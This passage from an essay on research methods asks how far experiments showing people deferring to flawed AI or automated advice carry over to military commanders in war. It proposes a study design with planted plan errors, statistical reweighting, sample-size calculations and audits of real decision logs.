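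When a treatment affected the public, elites responded differently in 12 of 28 cases (43%). When it affected elites, the public responded differently in 19 of 30 (63%). These percentages may be too high, because selecting the clearest effects in one group also selects results exaggerated by chance. Guntermann and Lenz consider the number of cases too small for strong conclusions. Even so, the results make it hard to use the 11.7% as a general justification for studying cadets in place of colonels.

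A factor can also have the same effect on two groups that behave very differently. If time pressure raises cadets' deference to flawed advice from 10% to 20%, and commanders' from 30% to 40%, the effect is 10 percentage points in both groups. A researcher who tested only cadets would measure that effect correctly but underestimate commanders' deference by 20 points.

In five of these experiments, Curtis Bram, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Dallas, found local politicians, state legislators and the public similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. We can infer little from this about who would notice that an armoured brigade will run out of fuel on the second day, because noticing that takes a good deal of training and wanting one's side to win takes none.

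### Decisions with nothing at stake

A cadet who misidentified an aircraft in the test caused no deaths, faced no inquiry and had no general waiting for the answer. With real stakes, refusing good advice and following bad advice both have more serious consequences, so the stakes would not necessarily make people more careful.

Suppose an officer thinks there is a 10% chance that a recommendation is wrong and has no way to check it. If *B* is the harm from acting on a wrong recommendation and *R* is the harm from refusing a correct one, accepting does less harm on average when 0.1*B* is less than 0.9*R*, which means when *B* is less than nine times *R*. If a flawed strike would kill a family, and refusing a sound one would delay an operation by an hour, she should refuse. If the recommendation is to shoot down a missile heading for her own battery, *R* may be as large as *B*, and she should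 accept. Real stakes push her towards refusing in the first case and accepting in the second, though she doubts the software equally in both.

When a commander has time to check, both kinds of harm give her a reason to do so. A survey participant has almost no reason to, since skipping the check does no harm and finishes the survey sooner. A test without stakes may well exaggerate deference in decisions that leave time to check. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* lists a decision's risk among the factors other than trust that can change reliance, so a trust questionnaire won't correct for the absence of risk in a test.

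People with nothing at stake can follow bad advice more than half the time. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates who were fulfilling a course requirement. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The researchers told those students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Six of the aid's instructions contradicted the other instruments. On average, these students followed 3.92 of the six, or 65%, and only one student followed none.

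These students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. The West Point cadets had no more at stake, yet followed wrong advice far less often, so a lack of stakes alone can't explain either rate. The tasks were also very different, since the students had to attend to a joystick throughout, while the cadets had one picture to look at.

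### Accountability and observation

Researchers have tested whether people treat machine advice more carefully when they expect to answer for their decisions. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found less automation bias among people who felt accountable. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reported that the bias fell when they made participants accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. If officers react the same way, the prospect of an inquiry should make them more careful in war than in a test.

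Mosier and colleagues made some professional pilots accountable in a cockpit simulator, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they had felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. But the researchers looked for this pattern only after the experiment, and careful pilots are likely both to feel responsible and to check the instruments, so the feeling may not have caused the checking. Perhaps students feel little responsibility for an imaginary aircraft until they are told they are accountable, while professional pilots already feel it. Commanders are probably more like the pilots, in which case the threat of an inquiry would change their behaviour less than the student experiments suggest.

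Accountability can also make decisions worse. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla's study of managers, *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, cites research in which people made worse decisions because they were anticipating what someone else would prefer. A colonel whose general has championed a planning tool may find it safer to be wrong by following the tool than by overriding it. If her general despises the tool, she may reject sound plans for the same reason. The effect of having to answer to a superior therefore depends on what the colonel thinks that superior wants to hear.

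The tool may weaken the feeling of responsibility that makes accountability work. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warns that military decision aids could diminish users' sense of moral agency. *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, blames organisations as much as individuals, arguing that scarce time, productivity targets and approval from above turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. Both warnings are plausible, but neither measures what officers do. Wilkins notes in a thesis on the subject that much of the research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people, and that surprisingly little examines how accountability works with modern technology.

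Participants in a test also know they are being watched. Commanders at war may be watched even more closely, since the software can log every approval and a superior may have the same screen open. The larger difference is that participants try to guess what the study is about. A cadet who reads that an algorithm is "still undergoing testing" may suspect a trick and look harder for a mistake. An officer at war has no reason to suspect a planted error unless she thinks the enemy put it there.

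### Sleep loss, hurry and fear

In the best experiment on how exhaustion affects the use of automated aids, sleepy people were more careful with the aid and less prone to automation bias, although one might expect them to check less and accept more. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011) describes the experiment, in which people supervised a simulated process with an aid that helped them identify and manage faults. Each person did this once by day and once at night, after more than 20 hours awake. The sleepy participants seem to have known that they were impaired and made up for it with effort, but they did worse on a secondary task.

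RT Magazine's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* reports a less comforting result from Washington State University, where sleep-deprived people had trouble using feedback when circumstances changed, however much they wanted to decide well. The two findings are compatible, because a tired officer might check each plan more often and still be slow to notice that the tool has become less accurate since yesterday.

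Neither result shows what happens after three weeks of broken sleep. The participants in the German laboratory knew they could go to bed in the morning, and extra effort may be much easier to sustain for one night than for a campaign. Staff officers also have more than one secondary task that they might neglect.

Time pressure has a more predictable effect on reliance, though the evidence is thinner than the title *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* suggests. The aid improved people's accuracy most when they had the least time to look at the faces, so relying on it was often sensible. An earlier version of the experiment with different faces showed the same pattern, but the results were not statistically significant despite a large sample, perhaps because people found those faces too easy to need help. The researchers then changed the task and tried again,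 and to their credit they reported both attempts.

None of these experiments frightened anybody, and an ethics committee would probably not approve one that frightened people as much as combat does. Fear also does not necessarily make people obey a machine. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread accurate data from their ship's combat system during a gun battle.

### Reweighting a test result

Even so, a result can sometimes be carried from one setting to another, and statisticians have worked out when. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the overall result from Los Angeles would be wrong for New York. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, though, a researcher can take the effect for each age from the trial and weight it by the share of New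 Yorkers of that age. In symbols:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

The star marks the new setting, here the war. The letter *x* stands for giving someone flawed advice, *y* for that person acting on it, and *z* for the kind of case. "Do" means the researcher decides who gets the flawed advice. The rate of deference in war is the average of the rates measured in the test for each kind of case, weighted by how common each kind is in war.

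Suppose officers in a test follow flawed advice 10% of the time when they can check it and 50% of the time when they can't, and that they would do the same in war.

| | Flawed advice they can check | Flawed advice they can't check | Overall deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of deference | 10% | 50% | |
| Share of cases in the test | 80% | 20% | 18% |
| Share of cases in the war | 20% | 80% | 42% |

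The rate of deference would be 18% in the test (0.8 × 10 plus 0.2 × 50) and 42% in war (0.2 × 10 plus 0.8 × 50). It more than doubles because fewer of the recommendations can be checked, even though no officer becomes more gullible in war.

Some evidence supports the pattern in the example, where people defer more when checking is impossible. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier findings that people rely more on automation when it is highly reliable and the work is hard to do by hand, and that failures on easy tasks damage trust more because people notice them. A test full of easy cases may therefore make people wary faster than a war would.

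The tool can change the mix of cases. A staff that can check 20 plans a day can check 80% of them when it receives 25, but only 20% when software produces 100. Pearl and Bareinboim's method then requires the mix that will exist once the tool is in use. An army that used the earlier mix would predict 18% and get 42%.

The method assumes that people respond alike within each kind of case, which may not be true if the categories are badly chosen. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. Age affects the response, and people with the same skill may be of different ages in the two cities, so matching them by skill can give the wrong answer. Matching by military rank could cause the same error. If an army at war promotes captains after four years instead of ten, its new majors will have fewer years of experience than the majors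 in a peacetime trial, but weighting the results by rank would treat the two groups as interchangeable.

### Conditions that nobody tested

Reweighting requires a measured error rate for every kind of case, but the 8.3% from West Point comes only from the easier rounds. The paper left out the harder ones, where cadets couldn't always check the advice. That was reasonable for a study of bias, since someone who can't verify advice may be right to take it, but it leaves no error rate for the kind of case that could be most common in a war. If 20% of cases can be checked, as in the example, the cadets' overall error rate could be anywhere from 1.7% to 81.7%, depending on their rate in the other 80%.

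The cadets completed those harder rounds, so the researchers could fill that gap with data they already have. But if a condition appears only in combat, such as a jammed network or false reports fed to the software, the trial has no data on how often participants defer to the software under it, and researchers can't work that out by reweighting the results from other conditions.

Suppose 30% of wartime decisions take place under a condition that no trial has included, and that officers are known to follow flawed advice exactly 18% of the time in the other 70%. The overall rate then lies between 12.6%, if officers never follow flawed advice in the untested condition, and 42.6%, if they always do. That 30-point gap equals the share of decisions made under the untested condition. Nonresponse in the cadet survey left a gap of 55.4 points for the same reason. Testing more people under the original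 conditions would not narrow either gap.

Pearl and Bareinboim show that when every part of the process might differ between test and war, the trial contributes nothing to the answer. A critic can easily raise that objection to any experiment by listing ways war differs. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because naming a threat looks prudent while stating an assumption invites attack. By their standard, a critic should say which difference would change the rate of deference, and anyone who applies a trial's result to war should say what has to stay the same.

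### Mechanisms that may carry over

An experiment can show why people follow bad advice even when it can't show how often they will do so in war. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Nobody should expect a brigade staff to miss 41% of whatever its software overlooks. But the explanation, that people stop looking for things a machine usually finds for them, requires only limited attention and an aid that is usually right, and a headquarters at war will have both.

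The reply is stronger when the same mechanism appears in different people doing different work. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, which is a better reason to expect it among colonels than any single experiment on students. Kertzer's comparison found that elites and the public seldom responded in clearly different ways, which adds some support, but only a limited amount because the treatments were weak.

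A convincing mechanism can still be wrong. In Reichenbach's laboratory, tired people checked more, although the claim that they check less had seemed as solid as any in this field. Accountability had an effect on students that did not appear when researchers imposed it on pilots. A mechanism that does operate in war may also meet a stronger one that counteracts it. For example, an officer who has stopped expecting errors may go back to checking everything after seeing an error kill a friend.

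How much the missing rate matters depends on the decision. A general who believes that people defer more when they can't check the software's plans can decide whether to give his staff the means to check more of them without knowing the rate. But to decide whether one officer can safely approve 50 strikes a day, he needs to know how many of the bad ones she will let through.

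## Study designs that would reveal deference to flawed advice

To learn how many bad plans its staffs would approve, an army has to give them some. A few military experiments already plant errors. In the West Point experiment, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time. In the Australian experiment, Dobos and colleagues detected no clear effect from incorrect labels in a small sample. Both experiments tested cadets alone at a screen, and in both the errors could appear before the cadets had learned to rely on the advice.

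An army can't assume that one of these results applies to its own tasks, because deference varies greatly with the task. The Houston Herald describes two target-identification experiments in which an AI gave random advice. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, participants reversed that choice 58.3% of the time in one experiment and 67.3% in the other. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time, but their accuracy fell to about 50% after they followed the advice.

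Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, has called for the Army to gather its own evidence. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he proposes controlled experiments at combat training centres that vary stress, fatigue and tempo and measure how soldiers use AI. He also wants to compare ways of presenting the AI's output, such as confidence scores, ranked lists and coloured indicators. These experiments would be useful, but one on fatigue would reveal little about deference unless the tired staff received some bad plans.

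### A model study

In the model study, five officers form a planning staff in a simulated command post. They spend five days on 100 problems, such as choosing where a supply convoy should cross a river, with about 20 minutes for each. They have a map, the latest reports, and tables of vehicle weights and fuel use. For most problems a planning tool recommends an option, and the senior officer then issues an order.

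| Days | Problems | What the staff receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 40 | Sound recommendations only |
| 3 to 5 | 60 | 45 sound recommendations, 5 subtly wrong ones, 5 problems with no recommendation, and 5 where the tool fails to warn of a hazard |

Each officer privately records a preferred option before the recommendation appears, as the West Point cadets did. This lets the researchers see what the advice changed. If four of the five officers had already picked the flawed option, the recommendation did little harm. But people who have committed to an answer may be harder to sway, and a busy staff would often read the tool's plan first. The researchers should therefore skip this step on a random half of the problems and check whether staffs follow more bad advice without it.

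A computer decides at random, separately for each staff, which problems come with flawed plans. Problem 63 may come with a flawed plan for one staff and a sound one for the next, so differences in difficulty between problems tend to even out. On problems with no recommendation, the screen says the tool is unavailable. Decisions on those problems show how well the staff still plans unaided after several days with the tool.

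The first flawed plan arrives at a random point on the third day, after at least 40 sound ones. Kahn and colleagues quote a finding by Lyell and Coiera that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A study that opens with mistakes is therefore likely to understate how much staffs will defer to a mature tool. The other failures follow at random intervals so that staffs can't learn when to expect them.

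Writing the errors is the hardest part. Each must be plausible, but the staff must be able to detect it from information they already have. For example, a plan might send the convoy to a fuel point that moved ten kilometres north overnight, according to a report from that morning. The plan looks sensible until the staff check it against the report. If they didn't have the report, it would be unfair to blame them for following the plan.

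Before the study, the researchers can give each flawed plan to ten experienced officers, tell them it contains a mistake, and allow them half an hour to find it. They should discard any mistake that fewer than nine officers find, and any that most officers spot within seconds. Real failures are a good source of mistakes to use. For example, the program in Las Vegas chose an infrared weapon without allowing for cloud, which a tired officer might overlook.

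A test with planted errors is more realistic than one with a tool that never fails. McCue drew this lesson from the experiment in which people with radios acted as perfect sensors. He recommended giving such stand-ins a rate of misses and false alarms, even if the experimenters had to choose the figures arbitrarily. If the concept then worked, the figures could serve as design goals. Similarly, if staffs cope well when one plan in 20 is flawed but badly when one in five is, the army learns something about how accurate its tool needs to be.

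### Consent and safety

The researchers must hide from the staffs when the errors will come, but they don't have to lie. They can say that they are studying how staffs use planning software, give the warning about mistakes that would accompany the tool in service, and promise a full explanation at the end. An unusually strong warning could make staffs ignore the tool, which Dobos and colleagues suspect happened with some of their cadets. The Australian Departments of Defence and Veterans' Affairs Human Research Ethics Committee approved their study, which included incorrect labels, so there is a precedent for approving this sort of design.

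McCue gives a practical reason to be more open. The Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory used to tell participants which questions an experiment would try to answer. The practice lapsed on the assumption that individual Marines didn't need such ideas, but the experiments suffered and the laboratory resumed the briefings. A study of deference can't be as open, because officers who know they are being tested on whether they catch planted errors will look for them. The researchers can still explain the tool, the timetable and which decisions belong to the staff. They will lose some of the benefit McCue describes, and should make up for it by showing each staff its own results afterwards.

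In a simulated command post, a flawed plan hurts nobody. If the study moves to an exercise with live vehicles or aircraft, the safety staff need a list of every planted error and the authority to stop the event. They should step in before anyone moves, but only after the commander has approved the flawed order, so that the researchers can record the decision.

McCue recalls that participants occasionally used their seniority to evade a controller's authority, and that the laboratory relied on majors to intervene when they did. A captain who may have to halt a colonel's order should have that authority in writing, and the colonel should see it before the study begins.

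### What to measure

The software can record most of what the researchers need, because a planning staff does much of its work on a screen. A log can capture each document opened and each order issued. By contrast, McCue estimates that following Marines around a mock city took about a fifth of the available manpower, because every fireteam needed its own observer.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
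| Following wrong advice (*d*) | Share of flawed recommendations whose flaw survives in the final order |
| Rejecting right advice (1 − *a*) | Share of sound recommendations that the staff discards |
| Omission errors | Share of hazards that the staff misses when the tool gives no warning |
| Time to detection | Minutes from the appearance of a flawed recommendation to the first recorded objection |
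| Checks made | Which sources the staff opens before deciding, and for how long |
| Final decision quality | Share of orders that independent judges rate as workable, compared with staffs without the tool |

The definition of following wrong advice has to cover staffs that amend a plan but keep its flaw, such as one that changes the convoy's start time but still sends it to the abandoned fuel point. Rejection is also hard to interpret. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a cadet who kept an answer may have distrusted the algorithm or just been confident in the answer, and they suggest letting participants actively override or dismiss a recommendation. The model study can do this with buttons for accepting, amending and rejecting, each asking for a one-line reason. If only rejection required a reason, staffs would have an incentive to accept.

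Measuring omission errors requires a comparison group without the software, because some staffs would miss the same hazards anyway. Time to detection is hard to summarize because some staffs never detect the error. Suppose five staffs receive the same flawed plan. Three object after 4, 10 and 15 minutes, and two never do. The average for the three that objected is just under 10 minutes, which understates how long detection took across the group. The median for all five is 15 minutes, and researchers should also report that 40% never objected.

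Checks are especially valuable because the researchers can count them on every problem, not only on the five for which each staff receives a flawed recommendation. If a staff opens the morning's reports for nearly every plan on Monday but only one in four on Wednesday, the researchers can see its vigilance decline before the first error arrives. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at Wharton found a similar decline among users of language models, who spent less and less time scrutinising the results. The researchers can't tell from a log whether an officer understood a document, so a high number of checks is weaker evidence than a caught error.

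The final measure guards against condemning a useful tool. Suppose staffs without the tool produce workable orders 70% of the time. With the tool, staffs produce them 96% of the time when its advice is sound and 45% when it is flawed. The drop from 70% to 45% shows that bad advice does real harm. But if *q* is the share of advice that is flawed, the staffs with the tool still do better overall as long as

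0.96(1 − *q*) + 0.45*q* > 0.70,

which is true until about 51% of the advice is flawed. This assumes that all bad orders do equal harm. If the tool's errors lead to worse disasters than the staff's own, the break-even point will be lower. The judges shouldn't know which staffs used the tool, since they may have opinions about it too.

Questionnaires can't replace any of these measures, as the trust scores at West Point suggest. In the experiments with random advice, participants reported a 16% boost in confidence when the AI agreed with them, although its agreement was due to chance. An army that relied on these ratings would have concluded that the AI was helping.

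Questions are still useful for learning why people acted as they did. McCue recommends debriefing participants at once, before they forget. One of his colleagues used to ask someone other than the squad leader to describe what had happened. In a staff, the most junior captain might be a good choice. Another analyst advised leaving the back of the questionnaire blank, because what gets written there might be more useful than the answers on the front. Researchers should ask about decisions straight away but reveal the planted errors only after the last staff has finished, or early participants will warn the others.

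### The number of staffs

To find out whether people defer to software in particular, the researchers need a second group of staffs that receive the same plans from a human planner. To avoid lying about the source, the researchers could have the software draft each plan and a planner review and sign it. They could then truthfully tell one group about the software and the other about the planner, though both accounts would be incomplete. For the flawed plans, the planner would have to know about the study.

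Suppose the researchers expect staffs to follow 50% of the flawed plans from software and 20% of those from a planner. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large if it exists, and they accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. If every decision were independent, the standard approximation would give the number of flawed-plan decisions needed in each group as

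*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 − 0.2)² ≈ 36.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

Decisions by the same staff are not independent. A staff with an officer who reads every report may catch all five errors, while a careless staff may miss all five. The correlation between a staff's decisions is 0 if they are no more alike than decisions by different staffs, and 1 if each staff either catches every error or misses every error. With *m* decisions per staff and a correlation of ρ, researchers must multiply the sample size they would need for independent decisions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For five decisions and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 2.2, so each group needs about 79 decisions, or 16 staffs.

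| Flawed plans per staff | Multiplier | Decisions per group | Staffs per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 47 | 24 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 79 | 16 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 133 | 14 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 240 | 12 |

Going from one flawed plan to five cuts the number of staffs needed in each group by 20, but going from five to ten cuts it by only two more. At this correlation, each group needs at least 11 staffs however many flawed plans the researchers plant. Planting ten flawed plans would also make the tool look so bad that staffs would start checking everything.

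The 0.3 is an assumption that a small pilot should test. At 0.1 each group would need about 10 staffs, and at 0.5 it would need 22. The expected difference matters even more, since telling 20% from 30% would require 128 staffs in each group. Recruiting a few spares would be sensible, because the approximation slightly underestimates the number needed when there are so few staffs, and some will drop out.

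Each staff can respond to a first failure only once, so 16 staffs provide only 16 observations of that response, however many errors are planted. That would be enough to show a serious danger but too few to compare two tools.

A third group of 16 staffs would receive no recommendations and provide the baseline for decision quality. The study would then use 48 staffs, or 240 officers, for a week each, for a total of 1,200 officer-days. Millennium Challenge 2002, with its announced 13,500 participants, would have used more than ten times as many person-days in a single day. But trained brigade staffs are scarce, and McCue notes that most force-on-force experiments struggle to reach five repetitions. That is a strong reason to begin in simulated command posts, perhaps at a staff college, where officers have to practise planning anyway.

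An army that can't find 48 staffs could have each one work both with the tool and without it. McCue advises putting the experimental condition first. Each staff then has more practice by the time it works unaided, so if it still did better with the tool, practice can't be the reason. In DASH-1, the Air Force had participants work unaided first. Organisers should also keep the design the same throughout, even if they see ways to improve it. In McCue's experience, planners who learn that an event will run more than once invariably want to vary the later runs, which leaves the analysts with several single trials instead of a sample.

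### An enemy, bad connections and more time

So far the model study has left out most of what makes war different from a classroom. McCue advises asking which parts of an experiment have to be real for its outcome to answer the question. In this study, the staff's information, deadlines and authority and the tool's appearance all have to be realistic. The sound of shelling is needed only if it changes how the staff treats advice.

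Degrading the network is the easiest addition. The researchers can delay the tool's data by six hours, or cut the connection, without changing anything else. The Marine Corps laboratory learned something useful by varying the accuracy of supporting fire in its Urban Warrior experiments. In the first, fire always landed exactly where the Marines aimed it. In the second, fire was realistically inaccurate, and it caused many casualties among friendly troops and civilians but did little damage to the enemy. In the third, the Marines used much more accurate weapons, and the harm fell enormously. McCue points out that the first experiment alone could not have shown how much accuracy mattered. Similarly, a trial run only with a perfect network cannot show how much delays or lost connections matter.

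An army would learn more from facing an opponent who can place false data where it does the most damage, but the results would be harder to compare. If the researchers gave a red team ten false reports to use whenever it liked during the week, each staff would face different errors, and the red team would improve with practice. In Urban Warrior, the same opposing unit fought in four experiments and learned from each, while every Blue force was new to its experiment.

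The two methods work well in sequence. A red team can play freely against a few staffs first, and the researchers can then replay its most successful deceptions to all the others as planted errors. Each staff in the main study faces the same deceptions, although the enemy can no longer react to what the staff does. This seems a better use of a red team than having it fight 48 separate battles.

Testing whole staffs is expensive because a staff of five officers counts as only one data point, but a study of individuals would miss changes in how a staff discusses advice. Hay describes NASA experiments in which some flight crews had an electronic checklist with automated cues and others had only paper. When the cues were wrong, the crews with the electronic checklist followed them more often and talked to each other less before deciding. Kahn and colleagues also suggest team experiments to test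 what happens when standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. An army with little money could test individuals first to find the most dangerous kinds of error, then test staffs only on those.

Even a five-day study is too short to show the effects of habit over months. A unit could use the tool in its ordinary training for six months, receiving about 50 recommendations a month, and researchers could plant five errors among the 300. Fewer than 2% of the recommendations would contain a planted error, which is far closer to a good tool's real performance than the error rates in most experiments. Many employers test their workers in a similar way by sending them fake phishing emails. Officers change jobs during six months, so the researchers should record who was on duty for each decision.

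Commanders may object that planted errors spoil the training. McCue is sceptical of such complaints about experiments in general, though he admits he has no rigorous basis for this. The errors would probably give the staff practice in checking plans, which it needs. They would do harm if a unit based later work on an uncorrected bad plan, so researchers should reveal an error after recording the decision if the rest of the exercise depends on it. These disclosures will make the staff more wary, so later results will understate deference.

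Officers may also lose confidence in a good tool. The researchers can reduce this risk by telling the officers at the end which errors were planted and how often the real tool errs. They should also check for a loss of confidence by giving the staffs another set of sound plans a month later and seeing whether they reject more than before. If they do, the army should count that loss as one of the study's harms.

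Requiring whole units to take part would avoid the bias that comes from relying on volunteers. An army can choose brigades by lot and order them to do the exercise as training, but ordering people to become research subjects is harder to justify, so officers should be able to withhold their data without their commander finding out. If they withheld data on 10% of the decisions, the uncertainty from the missing data would be at most 10 percentage points, compared with 55 among the West Point cadets.

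### Criteria and publication

The researchers should write down what each result would mean before the first staff arrives. McCue compares this to litmus paper, where everyone knows in advance that red means acid and blue means base. Philip Morse and George Kimball wanted criteria stated in advance even for experiments during hostile operations. This takes almost no effort, and it prevents an organiser from deciding afterwards that 40% deference was acceptable.

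Suppose an army decides that a single officer may approve the tool's plans only if staffs follow fewer than 30% of flawed ones. In the study, 16 staffs receive a total of 80 flawed plans and follow 16 of them, or 20%. The estimate is below 30%, but with a within-staff correlation of 0.3 the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 33%. The army should therefore specify whether the estimate or the top of the interval has to fall below 30%. The top of the interval seems the right choice for a decision about lethal force, and to meet that criterion the army would need either more staffs or a lower rate of following flawed plans.

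Miller (2025), in *Then What?*, argues that formal testing often comes too late to influence a system's design much, and that some fast-moving programmes may have no formal tests, only experimentation events. He wants those events to collect data repeatedly as the technology develops. Researchers could plant errors in them from the beginning, and would have to do so again after major software updates, because a new version may make different mistakes and staffs may have learned to catch only the old ones.

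Publishing failures is harder, and some of the secrecy is justified. An enemy who knew that American staffs overlook out-of-date fuel reports would know what to forge. But how often staffs follow flawed advice is much less sensitive than the details of the errors. An army could publish the design, the number of staffs and the main rates, and give the rest to cleared auditors. If even the rates might help an enemy, it could delay publishing them until it has changed the tool or the training.

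Failures should at least reach people inside the organisation. McCue complains that staff at the Marine Corps laboratory repeatedly redid earlier work, or denied that it had happened, because they hadn't read the laboratory's own reports. The Australian Army Research Centre's *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* reports that a pilot study led to a recommendation for more rigorous experiments with tighter controls, and that the researchers followed it when they designed the later experiment. They could do that because somebody had recorded the pilot's weaknesses.

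### Audits of real decisions

Nobody should plant errors in a system that selects real targets. For tools already in combat, the best available method is to audit the decision logs. The logs should record what the tool recommended, what was on the screen, which sources the staff opened, what the staff decided and when. Reviewers then judge whether each recommendation in a random sample was sound, using only what the staff could have known at the time. The reviewers should not know what the staff decided or how the operation ended.

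An audit starts from recommendations rather than disasters, so it counts the errors that crews caught, which official inquiries seldom do. It is also the only method here that observes commanders when lives are at stake, and it doesn't depend on volunteers.

Audits take a long time when errors are rare. If 1% of recommendations are flawed, reviewers have to examine about 3,600 to find 36 flawed ones. At half an hour each, that is 1,800 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. Reviewers can save time by examining every recommendation that later information contradicted and a smaller random sample of the rest, as long as they weight the two groups correctly. They still need the random sample because reviewing only suspicious cases would introduce the same selection bias as an inquiry.

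Audits have weaknesses that experiments don't. Reviewers may disagree about whether a plan was sound, so at least two should judge each one independently. Officers who know about the log may open documents without reading them. The log also can't show what the staff would have done without the tool, though events occasionally provide a comparison. If a faulty update reaches some units a week before others, analysts can compare the units' decisions during that week, but the units may have been fighting in different places.

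CSET recommends that units using decision-support software be certified regularly and share performance data with analysts and testers. A certification could include a day of problems with a few planted errors, based on mistakes the audits found in the field. Units would soon learn that the test contains errors, so they would probably do better on it than in war. Analysts could estimate how much better by comparing each unit's certification result with its decision log.
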